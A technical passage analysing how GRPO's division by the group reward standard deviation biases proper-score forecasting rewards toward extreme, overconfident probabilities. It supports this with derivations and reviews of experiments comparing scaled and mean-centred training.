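A surprising outcome spreads the scores out more, so GRPO divides its penalties by a larger number. Under the Brier reward, a report of 0.95 scores 0.02 better than one of 0.85 if the event happens and 0.18 worse if it doesn't. When the true probability is 0.9, the event happens nine times as often as it doesn't, so the two gaps balance and 0.9 is the best report. But if the reports in a group are centered around 0.9 with a spread of 0.05, group scaling divides the gap of 0.02 by about 0.01 and the gap of 0.18 by about 0.09, so both become about 2. The event still happens nine times as often as it doesn't, so the highest report now does best on average.

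In a tight bunch, the report $p$ gets an advantage of about $(p-m)/s$ if the event happens and $-(p-m)/s$ if it doesn't. The average is

$$\mathbb{E}[A(p)]\approx(2q-1)\,\frac{p-m}{s}.$$

The function $S$ no longer appears. The negative distance $-|p-y|$, the improper score from the start of the report, is linear in $p$, and its expected value, $-q+(2q-1)p$, has the same factor $2q-1$. The best forecast under this score is 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. As the forecasts in a group get closer together, group scaling turns any smooth proper score into something close to this one.

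Suppose the reports have a mean of 0.7, which is the true probability, and a standard deviation of 0.05. Without group scaling, the Brier reward gives a report of 0.70 an average advantage of +0.0025 in a large group, and gives 0.65 and 0.75 zero. These advantages are tiny because the model has little left to learn. With group scaling, 0.65 gets about −0.4, 0.70 gets +0.07 and 0.75 gets +0.4, so the largest advantage is more than a hundred times bigger and goes to a report above the true probability.

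At least two recent papers leave out the division for reasons like these. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence with a Brier reward, argues that dividing can magnify small differences in reward into unstable or extreme updates. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues that dividing makes the scale of the signal depend on which forecasts happen to be in the group. That paper compares forecasters trained with five different rewards, and dividing would have undermined the comparison, because all five rewards would have produced nearly the same advantages once the reports bunched together.

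With two rollouts per question, the reduction is exact even when the reports are far apart. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, and the higher report's advantage averages $2q-1$ under every strictly proper score, so the Brier and log rewards train the model identically. If a model reports 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often and the truth is 0.7, those reports have average advantages of −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The highest report does best, so there isn't even a tilted target between the truth and 1.

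Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) describes two forecasters competing for a single prize, which goes to the better score. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports more than 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. The paper also cites Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), who showed that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. GRPO with two rollouts is a single-prize contest on every question, with both forecasts coming from the same model.

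Witkowski and colleagues also consider dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores. This gives forecasters a reason to misreport, because the sum depends on the outcome. They shade their reports towards the less likely outcome, which is the opposite of the bias in GRPO. Their score is $1-(p-y)^2$. With honest reports of 0.8 and 0.9, the sum is 1.95 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't, so the division inflates scores in the unlikely outcome. The standard deviations of the same scores are 0.015 and 0.085, so GRPO's division inflates them in the likely outcome. The drift towards certainty therefore comes from dividing by the spread in particular. Witkowski and colleagues' remedy starts from a payment rule by Kilgour and Gerchak that subtracts the other forecasters' average score, much as GRPO subtracts the group average before it divides.

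Larger groups are harder to treat exactly. Gao and colleagues studied a reward that encourages a model to vary its answers to four-option questions. They found no closed formula for where scaled GRPO settles in this problem, so they computed that point numerically. A trained 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of it on every option, with groups of four and of eight. Their reward involves no uncertain outcome, so the result is not direct evidence about forecasts. It does support predicting where training will end by finding the point at which the expected update is zero.

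### When the small constant matters

All of this ignores the constant $\varepsilon$, which can stop the drift if it is large enough. The model comes to rest where the target equals its own average report, that is, where

$$\frac{m}{1-m}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0+\varepsilon}{\sigma_1+\varepsilon}.$$

When forecasts cluster tightly around their average $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the Brier reward gives $\sigma_1=2(1-m)s$ and $\sigma_0=2ms$. For $q=0.7$, $s=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, setting the target equal to the average forecast gives $m(2-m)=\tfrac73(1-m^2)$, so $m\approx0.77$. The target is above the average forecast when $m$ is below 0.77 and below it when $m$ is above 0.77, so the model would settle near 0.77, a moderate bias of about 0.07 above the true probability.

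For the log reward, the score spreads are $s/m$ and $s/(1-m)$, and the solution is simpler, $m=q+(2q-1)\,s/\varepsilon$. The same numbers give $m=0.90$. The log reward has larger score spreads than the Brier reward, so the same $\varepsilon$ limits the distortion less. If the expression for $m$ exceeds 1, there is no resting point and the forecast drifts to 1.

| $\varepsilon$ (with $q=0.7$ and $s=0.05$) | Brier reward: drift stops near | Log reward: drift stops near |
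|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | the edge |
| 0.000001 | the edge | the edge |

These figures are calculated for a tight cluster of reports with a fixed spread, and they become rough near 1. The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on its size relative to $s$. As the reports draw closer together, a given $\varepsilon$ reduces the drift more, and the resting point moves back towards the truth. In principle, even a tiny $\varepsilon$ would eventually have this effect.

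In practice, $\varepsilon$ is too small to help. Ye and colleagues used one millionth when they tested group scaling. In a group of 16, a single report that differs by one percentage point from the other fifteen produces a spread of 0.0024, more than two thousand times that constant. If a model reports whole percentages, the spread drops from about this size straight to zero, so it never enters the range where such a small $\varepsilon$ would help. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 or 1 would help, but it would be close to leaving out the division, as the earlier example with $\varepsilon=1$ showed.

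### Three or more outcomes

When a forecasting question has several possible answers, such as which of five candidates will win, the tilt needn't lead towards certainty at each step. Ye and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for it to sharpen a forecast, which is that the score spreads never decrease as we go from the most likely outcome to the least likely. The target then favours each likelier outcome over each less likely one at least as strongly as the truth does, so the share of the top outcome can't shrink, nor can the combined share of the top two, and so on. For two outcomes, the condition amounts to $\sigma_0\ge\sigma_1$ when $q$ is above one half, which for a tight bunch means that $m$ is above one half too.

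Ye and colleagues point out that without that condition, the tilt can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. They add that the weights change as the model changes, so group scaling doesn't optimize any single objective over the course of training. In their training runs, however, the distortion sharpened the forecasts.

The following examples, which are not from the paper, show all three effects for the Brier reward. Suppose the model's reports are close together and vary equally in every direction around a centre. The score spread for an outcome is then proportional to the distance between the centre and the forecast that gives that outcome probability 1. If the centre is the true distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), these distances are 0.51, 0.93 and 1.12. They increase from the most likely outcome to the least likely, so the sufficient condition holds. Dividing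 each true probability by its distance and rescaling to a total of 1 gives a target of about (0.74, 0.20, 0.06). If the centre of the reports moves to each new target, the target for the top outcome rises to 0.83 and then to 0.90.

Suppose the truth is the same but the model is badly wrong, with its reports centred on (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The model gives the lowest probability to the outcome that is actually most likely. That outcome now has the widest spread, and the target is (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). This target is flatter than the truth but much nearer to it than the model's reports are, so forecasts still move in the right direction.

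A shift is a bigger problem because it can change which outcome gets the highest probability. Suppose the truth is (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and the model's reports centre on (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The target is then (0.35, 0.56, 0.10), so the update rewards ranking the second outcome above the first, even though the first is more likely. If the model moves to each new target in turn, the first outcome overtakes the second only at the fifth target. Under mean-centred GRPO, the target would be the truth throughout. With two outcomes, the target can also fall on the wrong side of one half. For example, it can be 0.45 when the truth is 0.55 and the reports centre on 0.4.

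With several outcomes, forecasts need not drift to certainty either. If the true probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so that no outcome has a majority, and the model's forecasts start centred there, the first target is (0.44, 0.28, 0.28). If the spread of forecasts stays equal in all directions, the drift stops at about (0.52, 0.24, 0.24), where the target equals the centre. The forecast for the most likely outcome then stays about 12 percentage points too high.

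## How large is the effect in experiments?

Three research groups have trained the same model with and without group scaling, and they measured very different amounts of damage. In a simulation, group scaling destroyed the model's calibration. On prediction-market questions, it produced five times as many near-certain forecasts but worsened the Brier score by only 0.004. Some of this variation probably comes from how long each group trained, because the drift compounds during training and a longer run should end further from the truth.

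### A simulation with known probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec ran the cleanest test, since they set the true probabilities themselves. For each of 20 categories, they drew the hidden rate of yes answers uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Their toy model answers with a single token, a whole percentage from 1 to 99. It is a table of 1,980 adjustable numbers, one for each combination of category and percentage. They trained it on the log reward with four methods: GRPO, mean-centred GRPO, PPO, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Only plain GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

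| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the reports rank events. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher report than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5.

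GRPO pushed the report for every category to 0.99 or 0.01, which is enough to predict its whole row in the table. If the rates are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the categories above one half have an average rate of 0.75, and the model reports 0.99 for all of them, a gap of 0.24. The categories below one half have an average rate of 0.25 and a report of 0.01, also a gap of 0.24, so the ECE is 0.24.

Extreme reports give an AUROC of 0.75. An event that happened comes from a category above one half with probability 0.75, and an event that didn't happen comes from such a category with probability 0.25. A random pair with one event of each kind is therefore in the right order with probability $0.75\times0.75=0.5625$ and tied with probability 0.375, and ties count as half. Truthful reports would give 0.83 with very many categories, and the three other methods reached 0.82 with 20. Accuracy is 0.75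 for both truthful and extreme reports, because both are above one half for the same categories.

The damage looks worse still in terms of the reward that the model trained on. The following averages are calculations for evenly spread rates rather than published results:

| Reports | Average log reward |
|---|---|
| The true probability every time | −0.50 |
| Always 0.5 | −0.69 |
| A random whole percentage from 1 to 99 | −0.98 |
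| 0.99 above one half and 0.01 below | −1.16 |

After GRPO training on the log reward, a model earns a lower log reward than one that reports random percentages. Its extreme reports are on the same side of one half as the true probability, but a quarter of them turn out wrong, and each wrong report receives a penalty of 4.6.

Clipping the probability ratios might also distort the target, since it could cut off more of the advantage for one outcome than for the other. Bereket and Leskovec checked this by making ten updates on each set of samples instead of one, with the clipping constant $c$ set first to 0.2 and then to 0.001, where clipping happens constantly. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in every case. With ten updates, the ECE of the other three methods rose by 0.002 or 0.003, to at most 0.008, and it was the same for both values of $c$. Clipping therefore didn't cause the overconfidence, nor did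 it noticeably harm the methods that leave out the division.

The toy model is a table of independent numbers, which makes it very different from a language model. It writes no reasoning, what it learns about one category doesn't affect the others, and its large categories average out the randomness in individual outcomes. The simulation is best read as showing where the drift ends when nothing interferes with it, and that end point agrees with the tilted-target formula.

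### Predicting gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec then repeated the comparison with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and reasons in writing before it answers. The questions come from a published experiment in which biologists turned down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in a line of human cells and measured the activity of every other gene. The researchers condensed these measurements into 50 patterns and described each by its 15 most characteristic genes. They asked the model how likely it was that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern, again as a whole percentage from 1 to 99.

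Training used the log reward, groups of four rollouts and eight updates per batch. The model went through the training set 16 times, and the step counts imply that the set had roughly 6,000 questions. The test questions were about genes that did not appear in training.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
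| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The ECE here is larger than in the simulation because the questions are harder. If a forecaster is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, where confidence means the probability it gives to the outcome it favours. Adding GRPO's accuracy and ECE therefore gives an average confidence of about $0.67+0.29=0.96$, close to the format's maximum of 0.99. The models trained with the other three methods were equally accurate and had an ECE about one eighth as large.

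Two choices in the design affect how to read the 0.292. One concerns which saved version of each model went into the table. For PPO, RLOO and mean-centred GRPO, the researchers picked the version with the highest reward on a separate validation set, which in all three cases came from the fifteenth pass through the data. GRPO's validation reward started to fall early in training. They nevertheless evaluated GRPO at the fifteenth pass as well, because they wanted to see what it converges to. Anyone who watched the validation reward and stopped when it peaked would have ended up with a less overconfident model than the one in the table. So the figure answers the question of where scaled GRPO goes, and it overstates what a careful practitioner would lose. (That practitioner would still have to cut training short.)

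The other choice is the mix of questions. Strong effects are rare in the original experiment, but the researchers built a set in which half of the answers are yes. They counted an effect as strong if it had less than a 1 percent chance of belonging to the group of effects nearest zero, and they took an equal number of the most clearly unremarkable cases for the no answers. Leaving out the borderline cases makes the questions easier than real ones. The balanced mix also means that probabilities calibrated on this set have to be corrected before they apply to the original experiment. If only 5 percent of the effects there were strong, an honest report of 0.6 on the balanced set, which is odds of 1.5, would correspond to a probability of about 0.07.

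The balance between yes and no answers probably also made GRPO's failure easier to see. If only 5 percent of the answers were yes, most true probabilities would be far below one half, and the drift would take nearly every report to 1 percent. The model would still be about 95 percent accurate, and its ECE would be only about 0.04, the gap between a report of 0.01 and a rate of 0.05. But it would no longer distinguish a gene with a 2 percent chance of a strong effect from one with a 20 percent chance.

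Both experiments report only one training run per method. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the gaps in ECE, because they are very large and the three unscaled methods agree closely.

### Prediction-market questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a larger, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on real events with the Brier reward. Each question came with news headlines from before the forecast date. The test set consists of about 3,300 Polymarket questions that resolved after all of the training questions. The GRPO and mean-centred GRPO runs use the same learning rate, group size of four, clipping constant and penalty for drifting from the reference model. They differ only in whether the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, so this is a controlled comparison.

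The effect is most visible in the spread of the forecasts. The model trained with GRPO put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The model trained with mean-centred GRPO put 7.9 percent in those ranges. The reasoning behind the extreme forecasts was sometimes openly doubtful. In one case the GRPO model wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". In another it estimated the chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference as almost zero.

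A large share of extreme forecasts doesn't prove overconfidence, though. Many prediction-market questions are nearly settled, and a forecaster who recognizes them should give extreme probabilities, just as someone forecasting rain in a desert should say 1 percent almost every day. The 7.9 percent could equally be a sign of underconfidence.

The Brier scores help settle this. An earlier version of the paper reports them for each method after training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions. The scores count one option per question, and lower is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It went through its training data four times, while the other methods used each question once. ReMax, another of the methods, subtracts a baseline without dividing by the spread.

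| Method | Brier score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.214 | 0.207 to 0.221 |
| GRPO | 0.210 | 0.200 to 0.220 |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.206 | 0.199 to 0.213 |
| DPO | 0.205 | 0.197 to 0.213 |
| ReMax | 0.197 | 0.190 to 0.204 |

A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated has an average Brier score of $p(1-p)$ on the events to which it gives probability $p$. In the outer tenths this is at most 0.09, and elsewhere it is at most 0.25. With 39.3 percent of its forecasts in the outer tenths, a calibrated forecaster would therefore score at most

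$$0.393\times0.09+0.607\times0.25\approx0.187.$$

GRPO's score was 0.210, and even the low end of its interval is above the bound of 0.187. If the share and the score describe the same run, as they seem to, the model was overconfident and wasn't just facing easy questions. Mean-centred GRPO scored 0.206, well below its corresponding bound of 0.237, so this test doesn't rule out that its forecasts were calibrated.

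The models trained with mean-centred GRPO weren't very well calibrated. The earlier version reports an ECE of 0.051 for ReMax and one 0.046 higher, or about 0.097, for mean-centred GRPO. The untrained model's ECE was 0.118, and standard GRPO's was further from ReMax's than mean-centred GRPO's was. Leaving out the division removes a push in the wrong direction, but the model still has to learn calibration from the outcomes, and one pass through 10,000 questions with a small learning rate improved it only a little. Training on a further 100,000 generated questions, with a penalty for gibberish, brought mean-centred GRPO's ECE down to 0.050.

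GRPO's Brier score is 0.004 worse than that of mean-centred GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues tested each method against ReMax but did not report a test between the two, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired test could be more precise than the intervals suggest, but based on the published numbers, the effect on the Brier score is small and uncertain. GRPO still scored slightly better than the untrained model.

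The widths of the intervals also reflect the extreme forecasts. GRPO's interval is 0.020 wide and mean-centred GRPO's is 0.014 wide, on the same number of questions, so GRPO's squared errors vary more from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 against 0.21. Forecasts near 0 and 1 increase this variation because their squared errors are close to either 0 or 1. GRPO's model therefore got a similar average score with more forecasts that were almost exactly right and more that were badly wrong.

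The best-performing model in the paper comes from ReMax, and it is tempting to conclude that ReMax is a better remedy than simply dropping the division. In the version that the *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in November 2025, the final ReMax model has a Brier score of 0.190 and the final mean-centred GRPO model has 0.192. The two differ in more than the way of computing advantages, however. The learning rate for ReMax was twice as high. Its score also comes from averaging seven forecasts per question, and averaging improves a Brier score by itself. For any set of forecasts $p_i$ of one event, with average $\bar p$,

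$$\tfrac1n\sum_i(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\tfrac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The averaged forecast therefore beats the typical single forecast by exactly the variance of the forecasts, whichever method trained the model. In the earlier version of the paper, averaging lowered ReMax's score from 0.195 to 0.193, while mean-centred GRPO scored 0.197, so averaging accounted for about half of the gap between the final models.

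The higher learning rate may account for much of the rest. Single forecasts from ReMax led those from mean-centred GRPO by 0.009 after 10,000 questions, but by only 0.002 after 110,000. This would be expected if both methods were converging to the same result and ReMax was getting there faster, although the longer runs also differed in the penalties for gibberish. The two methods also performed similarly in a simulated betting exercise in the journal version. When the models bet on each of 1,265 markets, ReMax earned $52 and mean-centred GRPO earned $54, on stakes of about $430 each.

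### Matched runs on questions with many options

The experiment by Ye and colleagues is the most demanding test so far. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token. It searches a dated archive of news articles and then gives a probability for every possible outcome. Groups contain 16 rollouts. The researchers trained the model with and without group scaling under both the Brier reward and the log reward, for four runs in total. The two runs under each reward used the same starting model, data, optimizer, formatting penalties and search system.

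The test set has 230 events that closed between March and May 2026, after the last training event. Of these, 190 have more than two possible outcomes, and the average is about eight. Forecasting each event on several dates gives 797 tasks, and four rollouts per task give 3,188 forecasts per model. Brier scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 2 (lower is better), and log scores are averages over all forecasts (higher is better). All figures are from step 39, the last checkpoint in the comparison.

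| | Brier reward, with scaling | Brier reward, without | Log reward, with scaling | Log reward, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable answers (of 3,188) | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Brier score, all answers | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Brier score, usable answers only | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Log score, all answers | −2.01 | −1.52 | −2.13 | −1.54 |
| Log score, usable answers only | −1.81 | −1.51 | −2.11 | −1.52 |

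For comparison, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on these events, and giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. Mean-centred GRPO improved the model under both rewards. Training with group scaling made it worse, to about the level of giving every option the same probability.

Part of this comes from formatting failures, which the "usable answers only" rows exclude. An answer with no valid set of probabilities receives the worst possible score, 2 on the Brier scale and −6.91 on the log scale. The scaled run under the Brier reward produced 121 of these, nearly 4 percent of its answers. Removing them shrinks the Brier gap in that pair from 0.090 to about 0.04 (the rows are calculated from the published totals). Under the log reward, unusable answers were rare in both runs, and the gap stays at about 0.09. That rarity makes it hard to tell whether the division caused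 the formatting failures under the Brier reward.

Ye and colleagues handled this by comparing the two models in each pair only on tasks and rollouts for which both gave a usable answer. That left 3,064 forecasts for the Brier reward and 3,165 for the log reward. On these matched forecasts, leaving out the division improved both scores significantly under both rewards. The scaled models got steadily worse during training, both on the score they were trained on and on the other one. This rules out a reasonable trade-off in which a small loss on one score led to a gain on the other.

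The log score, converted back to a probability, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual outcomes. Under the log reward, this mean is about 22 percent without group scaling and about 12 percent with it.

The researchers split the Brier score into reliability and resolution and found that most of the loss was in reliability. The scaled models separated likely from unlikely outcomes about as well as the others, but their probabilities were too extreme. They were also more confident on average, and their forecasts had lower entropy, with the probability concentrated on fewer outcomes. The split is only approximate because the researchers treated each option in a multiple-choice question as a separate yes/no forecast and sorted all the forecasts into ten bins of equal width. With eight options per question, most forecasts are close to zero and fall into the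 lowest bin, which hides the difference between 1 and 5 percent. A finer split might show a somewhat larger or smaller loss, but it is unlikely to reverse the finding, because confidence, entropy and the calibration of the top choice all support it.

Of the two scaled runs, the one with the log reward was clearly worse on usable answers, at 0.78 against 0.71. Group scaling makes the two rewards nearly interchangeable when the reports in each group are close together, but rollouts in this system read different articles, so their forecasts probably differ too much for that approximation to hold. Chance may also have played a part, since there is only one training run for each of the four settings.

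The main weakness of the study is that its intervals don't measure how much a second training run from the same starting point would differ. They come from resampling the test events 10,000 times, keeping all the forecasts for an event together. This is the right way to handle several forecasts of one event, but it measures only how much the result depends on the choice of events. The same result appeared under two different rewards, which partly makes up for this. The comparison also covers fairly little training. The paper mentions runs of 120 steps, and because the gap was still growing at step 39, a longer run would probably have shown a larger one.

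### Why accuracy doesn't register the damage

None of this shows up in accuracy, the usual headline number. In both experiments by Bereket and Leskovec, the scaled and unscaled models had the same accuracy to within a percentage point. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the top-ranked outcome was correct (p = 0.099 and 0.114). With p-values this low and 230 events, the tests may have missed a small real difference. Turtel and colleagues measured the Brier score and calibration but did not report accuracy.

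Accuracy held up on yes/no questions because it depends only on which side of one half a report falls, and the drift moves reports towards the correct extreme. With more options, the division can change which outcome gets the highest probability, so accuracy could have fallen, but it also held up in an experiment where most questions had several options.

The loss matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to make a decision. If a precaution costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 when an event happens, it is worth taking whenever the event's probability is above 0.2. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the simulation, someone who follows truthful reports pays 18 per event on average, and someone who ignores the forecasts and always takes the precaution pays 20. Someone who follows reports of 0.99 and 0.01 pays 22.5, because the model reports 0.01 for every event with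 a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, so they skip precautions worth taking. If the precaution costs 50 instead, the threshold is 0.5, which is the only threshold that accuracy tests, and the truthful and extreme reports lead to the same choices and the same average cost of 37.5.

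## When does the division leave the goal of training intact?

When a maths problem has a fixed answer, dividing by the spread changes only how strongly the model trains on that problem. With forecasts, the division also changes which report is best, because questions that resolve yes and questions that resolve no pull the same report in opposite directions, and the division changes how much each group counts.

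### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one, and $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right. The group's rewards have mean $k/G$ and standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The table gives the advantages for groups of eight.

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Right answer: centred | Right answer: scaled | Wrong answer: centred | Wrong answer: scaled |
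|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +0.875 | +2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +0.500 | +1.00 | −0.500 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.125 | +0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

Right answers have positive advantages in every row and wrong answers have negative ones, with or without the division. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the scaled values when a share $h$ of the answers is right. A right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-h)/h}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{h/(1-h)}$.

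Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does to the update. Let $\bar u_+$ be the average of the gradients $u_i$ over the right answers and $\bar u_-$ their average over the wrong ones. Adding up the centred advantages gives an update of $\sigma^2(\bar u_+-\bar u_-)$, and dividing by $\sigma$ leaves

$$\sigma\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

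The difference in brackets points from wrong answers towards right ones, and the factor in front is the group's weight. Under mean-centred GRPO, a group with one right answer in eight has 44 percent of the weight of an evenly split group (0.109 against 0.25). With group scaling, it has 66 percent (0.331 against 0.5). A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no weight under either method.

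The average over many groups follows from one more fact, and this step is not in their paper. The probabilities of answering right and answering wrong add up to 1, so any change that makes right answers more likely makes wrong answers less likely by the same amount. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $h$, the expected update is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{h(1-h)}\,\nabla_\theta h.$$

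For any group size above 1, the expected update for a question is the gradient of the success rate multiplied by a positive number. Group scaling therefore changes the update's length but not its direction, and the best answer stays the best. A forecast differs because its update has two parts, $g_1$ and $g_0$, which cancel at the truthful report only if each has its correct weight.

### Easy and hard questions

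Group scaling makes the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta h$ depend on how hard the question is, whereas under mean-centred GRPO it is $(G-1)/G$ for every question. With group scaling and groups of eight, the factor is 1.86 for a question that the model gets right half the time and 2.47 for one that it gets right 5 percent of the time, so the harder question gets a third more weight. In very large groups the factor approaches $1/\sqrt{h(1-h)}$, which is 2 and 4.6 for the same two questions. The factor is the same for a question that the model gets right 95 percent of the time as for one that it gets right 5 percent of the time.

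In that limit, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{h}$ over the questions instead of the average of $h$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Both averages are highest when the model answers every question correctly, but they weight partial progress differently, which matters if the model can't get every question right.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with published success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. They looked at the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates above 90 or below 10 percent. For large groups, the division raises this share from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the division raised it only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because most groups for these problems have all correct or all incorrect answers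 and contribute nothing.

That run simulated 6,000 problems for 150 steps, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After training with group scaling, the quarter of problems that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for mean-centred GRPO. Each problem had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not hurt another, as it can in a language model. Some of the gap may also come from faster training, since $\sigma$ is at most one half and the scaled update is therefore at least twice as large at the same learning rate. The run confirms the formulas but provides little evidence about which weighting is better for a real model.

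Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight is a defect. The developers of Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, call the extra weight a difficulty bias, and Bereket and Leskovec distinguish that complaint from their own finding about overconfidence. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) treats the weight as useful. It measures how far a reward would move the model from its starting point. With raw right-or-wrong rewards, this distance is proportional to $h(1-h)$, so it nearly vanishes for very hard questions. With scaled rewards, it is about the same for every question the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

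Difficulty also affects the bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* finds among groups with both right and wrong answers. If the model gets a question right 5 percent of the time, a right answer in a mixed group of eight has an average centred advantage of +0.83 instead of the true +0.95. Dividing the true advantage by the true standard deviation would give 4.36, but no answer in a group of eight can get more than the 2.65 in the table.

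The paper's correction compares each question's success rate with a running average for the model. On harder questions, it enlarges the advantages of right answers and shrinks the penalties of wrong ones. With this correction, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on five maths benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 48.7 percent, and on one benchmark nearly all the gain came from the hardest problems. Giving right and wrong answers different weights is safe here because rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones push the model in the same direction.

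Reweighting is riskier for forecasts than for maths problems. Maths problems trade off against each other only weakly, through shared parameters, but the model has to report the same probability for all forecasting questions it can't tell apart.

### An answer with a stated confidence

Some models do both tasks at once. They answer a question that has a fixed answer and also state the probability that their answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model this way and call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Let $z$ be 1 if the rollout's answer is right and 0 if not, and let $p$ be its stated confidence. The reward is

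$$z-(p-z)^2.$$

They prove that the best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and to state its probability truthfully. An answer with a chance $h$ of being right earns $h^2$ on average if its probability is reported truthfully, so answers more likely to be right earn more. This result would not hold for the log reward, because a truthful answer with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

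Damani and colleagues note that a written answer is either right or wrong, and that the uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge. Each rollout gives its own answer, so rollouts in the same group can have different labels, unlike those in a forecasting group. The effect of group scaling on this reward depends on whether the labels differ. The analysis in the next three paragraphs is not from their paper.

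In a group with both right and wrong answers, GRPO divides all the rewards by the same number, so the division can't shrink the penalty for confident wrong answers relative to the gain for confident right ones. In a large group, the share of right answers is also close to $h$ every time, so the divisor is nearly constant for a given question and truthful confidence remains the best report.

In small groups, the answers are often all correct or all wrong by chance. Suppose the model is correct 70 percent of the time and its confidences are truthful, around 0.7 with a spread of 0.05. In groups of four, 24 percent are all correct and fewer than 1 percent are all wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.6 to 0.7 in a mixed group, mostly because of the difference between correct and wrong answers, but only about 0.03 in an all-correct group, where only the confidences differ. Dividing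 by it makes a given difference in confidence count about 20 times as much in all-correct groups. Higher confidence always scores better in those groups, so the model learns to be overconfident. With 32 rollouts per group, this effect almost disappears, because only about one group in 90,000 would be all correct.

A larger group doesn't help if the model gives the same answer every time. All the rollouts then share one label, so the reward for a right answer cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. This leaves only the Brier reward on a single shared outcome, as in forecasting. If such answers are right on seven out of ten similar questions and the confidences are bunched around 0.7, the average reward after group scaling is highest at a confidence of 0.84, and this target rises as the confidences do.

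RLCR avoided both problems because Damani and colleagues left out the division. They say in an appendix that they followed Turtel and colleagues, and that leaving it out might help the model learn from extremely miscalibrated examples. They sampled 32 answers per question with a 7-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model trained only on correctness had an ECE of 0.37, and the RLCR model had 0.03. On maths problems the figures were 0.26 and 0.10. Accuracy was within one percentage point in both comparisons. These results come from mean-centred GRPO, so they aren't evidence that confidence training works with group scaling.

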